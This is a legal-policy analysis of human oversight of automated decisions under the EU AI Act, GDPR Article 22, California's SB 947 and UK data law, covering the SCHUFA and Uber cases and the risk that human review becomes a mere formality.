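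The experiment cannot show how oversight works inside a real organisation. Participants had no colleagues to consult and no lawsuit to fear, and they could not meet an applicant or ask for a missing document. They had to pick someone from every pair, so they could not use the power to stop the system. They also had none of the training that Article 26 requires, and only a few euros at stake. Oversight might work better with training and legal liability, or worse with long days and heavy caseloads. The experiment is a strong reason not to assume that oversight prevents discrimination, but it is much weaker evidence of what well-trained staff with regular feedback could do.

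### Why oversight might still make decisions fairer

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi defend oversight in *Better Together?*, a 2025 law article that shares its title with the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills. They argue that people can correct a system's biases, answer for its results and bring empathy to its decisions.

The Joint Research Centre's results count against the argument about bias but hardly affect the argument about accountability. Nobody can sue an AI system, so putting a person in charge of it gives victims someone to hold responsible and gives that person a reason to be careful. But Green, in his survey of oversight policies, identified a danger that the overseer may take the blame for a tool that somebody else chose.

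Corrêa and her co-authors illustrate the value of empathy with a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he is caring for his siblings, and gives him more time. A grading program that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised him. The teacher could help only because she spoke to him, but Article 14 does not require overseers to hear from the people they decide about. A recruiter who sees only six characteristics and a grade has little basis for empathy.

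Corrêa and her co-authors conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. Their criticisms include how it splits the duty between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations meant to help overseers can make them rely on the system more.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

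An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, suggested a more direct safeguard. Providers would have to run randomised trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If overseers could not correct a system's biases, nobody could use it in that form. The writer's research found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

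The Act does not require human oversight arrangements to be tested for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing each arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. They suggest a checklist based on current research as a cheaper alternative.

A useful test could be fairly small. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new screen design raises the share of wrong recommendations that overseers catch from 40% to 50%. To detect this reliably, it would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each of two groups. Forty overseers per group could be enough if each reviewed ten wrong recommendations mixed in with a larger number of correct ones. In practice, the provider would need somewhat more overseers, because some are consistently more careful than others.

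It is harder to decide who would run the test. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently need assessment by an outside body, so most providers would test their own products. Providers also cannot reproduce the workload and pressures in each customer's office, so deployers would have to repeat the test with their own staff, perhaps by planting a few wrong recommendations in the normal flow of cases and correcting them before they took effect.

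### How the rules can change

The Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an amendment within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

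*Article 112* of the Act also requires the European Commission to assess every year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need amending. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate, among other things, whether Annex III needs entirely new areas. It must also deliver a broader report on the Act by 2 August 2029. These are all forms of what Bennear and Wiener call discretionary adaptation. No provision would automatically tighten the oversight duty or suspend a system if overseers turned out to miss most errors.

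Much of the practical detail will come from technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement, and standards are easier to revise than the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that providers would have to keep up with new findings. They acknowledge that industry could capture the standard-setting process. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for them.

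Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Member states can share one. Sandboxes may include supervised tests in real conditions. These would be a good opportunity to find out, before a system goes on sale, whether its overseers notice its mistakes.

### The Omnibus: learning or retreat

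The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and changed when they apply:

| | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| First four-yearly evaluation | 2 August 2028 | Unchanged |
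| Older systems for public authorities comply | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply at a higher cost and without knowing exactly how. Before proposing the change in November 2025, the European Commission had called for evidence, held sessions where companies described their experience, and consulted a panel of small firms.

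AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives a different account. It calls the political agreement of May 2026 the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation, and says that machinery was exempted after the German chancellor lobbied for it. The exemption is partial, because the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus also does not look like a general retreat, because it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

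By the standard of McCray, Oye and Petersen, lawmakers collected evidence and changed the rules in response, but that evidence concerned only costs and readiness. It could not show whether the oversight duty protects people, because nobody had yet had to comply with the duty. The Commission's own researchers had evidence about oversight itself, but it led to no change in either article.

The treatment of older systems looks more like a retreat. The high-risk duties cover a system launched before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and this exemption also applies to new copies of the same model. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14. Its maker would have a reason to avoid major improvements, which could bring the program under the rules. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay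 gives companies 16 more months to use it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether they change or not.

Other amendments could weaken human oversight in some ways and support it in others. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support this understanding, though Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the Act, which for some products could include Article 14. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer could use such data to check whether recruiters' overrides disadvantage a minority, although the Omnibus does not require such checks.

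Lawmakers postponed the duties but not the reviews. Under the original timetable, the evaluation due in August 2028 could have drawn on two years of experience with Annex III systems. It will now be able to draw on eight months, and the duties for AI in regulated products will begin on the day it is due. The broader report a year later will be able to draw on 20 months of experience with Annex III systems and 12 months with AI in regulated products.

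## Laws against decisions made by machine alone

The AI Act's oversight duty will not apply before December 2027, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted decisions in which no person takes part since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Examples from National Law Review include loss of income, denial of credit or insurance, and rejection of a job application.

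An organisation may still let a machine decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify a fully automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that the decision is automated, roughly how it is made and what the consequences may be. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

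The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult because neither the article nor its safeguards apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had chosen whether to lend.

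The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because another company had calculated it. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

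After this ruling, a lender cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. But the Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the article to apply, and frequent agreement between a bank's decisions and the scores does not prove reliance. Bail judges in Dane County agreed with about 70% of the risk tool's recommendations without seeing them. Bank staff who read applicants' payslips might likewise refuse many of those with low scores without seeing the scores. A regulator could look at applicants with low scores but otherwise good files. If the bank refused nearly all of them, the score probably determined the outcome.

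The ruling also strengthened applicants' claims to an explanation. PPC Land (2026) reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores.

### The fine for Uber's automatic deactivations

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers (171 of them, according to PPC Land). The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) confirms that the fine is against Uber B.V., the Dutch company, and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc.

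The case covers 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The Dutch regulator found that drivers with low ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or permanently.

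The Dutch privacy authority found that the deactivations were solely automated, because of what CNIL calls the "complete absence of human intervention", and that they seriously affected drivers, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that this kept drivers from properly understanding and challenging what had happened.

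Suspending a driver by machine alone would break the rule even if the driver had committed fraud, so the fine does not show how often Uber's software was wrong.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

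The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the cap was about €1.78 billion and the fine was 46% of it. The authority's summary does not show how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the failure to inform drivers. The authority says Uber has since stopped both.

Uber has appealed, and Newman reports that the appeals could take several years. Courts may overturn the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then was still being challenged by companies or had been annulled by courts.

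The drivers get nothing from the fine, even if Uber pays it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Courts can also give drivers their work back. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order that gave Uber one week to restore several drivers' accounts.

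In a newer collective claim, published on Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, the claimants argue that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses which driver gets it. Nobody could review each of those decisions in the seconds before a passenger gives up. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it assigns work.

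### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it will apply to employers from 1 July 2027. The statute covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. An employer that gives the output less weight need not have the decision corroborated.

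The statute defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing five people for low productivity. If the company sends the letters automatically, it has relied solely on the system. If a manager checks the recommendations and then sends the letters, the company has probably relied on it primarily. If the manager was already considering dismissals because of complaints from supervisors, and the system's recommendation was one more reason, the company can argue that it relied on the system neither solely nor primarily.

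The person who corroborates the decision may use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But the statute also allows them to use the same data that produced the output. If a faulty scanner records an hour of work as idle time, the productivity score falls, and a reviewer who checks the scanner log will find an idle hour that matches the score without learning whether the employee was working. A short conversation with the employee might reveal the fault, but the statute does not require one.

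An earlier draft asked for more. The table compares the final text with the version of March 2026, as an analysis by the California Legislature describes it:

| | March 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must check | The output assists the decision | The employer relies primarily on the output |
| What the person must do | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if necessary with the system's own data |
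| Deactivating a worker's account | Covered | Not listed |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Access to data | A copy of the worker's last 12 months of data | A description of the employee's data |

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed a right for workers to sue. GovBuddy's summary still states that workers can sue, but the statute leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The word "deactivation" remains in one sentence about the burden of proof, apparently by mistake. California law generally treats drivers for apps such as Uber as independent contractors, so the final version probably would not help a driver in the French complainants' position.

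The burden of proof is the strongest part of the law. Once the commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output. The employee receives this notice with the decision and may already have lost the job by then.

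The basic penalty of $500 per violation is weak, since 126 unlawful dismissals would cost an employer $63,000. A court can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop, but only if an official brings a case.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in its decisions or, at lower cost, by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommends. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 called the second practice "quasi-automation" and warned that rules for fully automated decisions would not apply to it.

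A human reviewer who has no real say can leave people worse off than a machine that openly decides alone. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that admits a decision was automated and relies on a contract to justify it must offer a human hearing and a way to contest the result. A company that successfully claims human involvement owes neither under that article, even if the decision was automated in practice, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

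SmarterArticles reports that in 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told American labour officials that the company's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time employees at its Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs for inefficiency in just over a year. Amazon later denied that dismissals were automatic and pointed out that supervisors could override the system. We can't tell whether that power made any difference without knowing how often supervisors used it.

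In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against inventing human involvement to avoid Article 22. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance also requires reviewers to use their authority when a case calls for it. Hennis (2026) adds in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that reviewers need to see why the system flagged a particular person, and need enough time and standing to disagree.

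An investigator could look for these signs:

| Sign | What suggests real review | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Reviewers keep a file open long enough to read it | An open file may be an unread file |
| Information | Reviewers see the reasons for a flag and evidence from outside the system | The system may have shaped which evidence anyone collected |
| Authority | Reviewers can change the result without risking their targets or their jobs | They may never use the power |
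| Record of overrides | Reviewers sometimes reach a different result | An accurate system gives them few reasons to |

The record of overrides is the easiest sign to count, but it means little unless the investigator knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 recommendations in a row. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and she catches half of its errors, she should override 2.5% of its recommendations. The chance of 200 straight approvals would then be

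0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

so she is almost certainly catching fewer errors than that. If the system is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9975²⁰⁰, or about 61%, and her record is unremarkable. Hennis wants reviewers to depart from the system often enough to prove that they can. Applied to a very accurate system, that test would reward needless overrides.

The fine against Uber does little to settle how much human review is enough, because the Dutch authority found that there had been none. An Amsterdam appeal court had considered that question in 2023, in a separate case about drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed those decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Judges can therefore recognise when human review is only nominal, but only after somebody has brought a case and obtained evidence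 of what happened inside the company.

California's approach reduces the incentive to avoid the rules by appointing a nominal reviewer, because an employer that does so usually still relies primarily on the system and so remains covered by the law. The employer must also prove that somebody corroborated the output. But a reviewer who spends a minute comparing the score with the data behind it may satisfy the statute, whereas the EU demands more of the reviewer.

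### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most serious decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data. The law covers the same kinds of decisions as before. The UK regulator's examples, listed by the law firm Cripps, include recruitment, credit, insurance and access to public services.

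The British rule moves human review from before the decision to after it. Under it, Uber could probably suspend a driver automatically if it told him so and had an employee hear his objection, though he could lose income in the meantime. Companies also have less reason to hire nominal reviewers, since they no longer need one to make automation lawful. They could still use one to avoid the safeguards, which apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation. That could settle the question faster than court cases, but it lets a government that uses many such systems write the definition.

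In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction, in a package of amendments separate from the Omnibus that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition. According to PPC Land, the new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed and clarify that a company can decide by machine alone even if a human could have made the same decision. Uber could then have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers made automatic deactivation necessary, though it would still have had to inform the drivers.

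National governments resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the whole package, and that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own.
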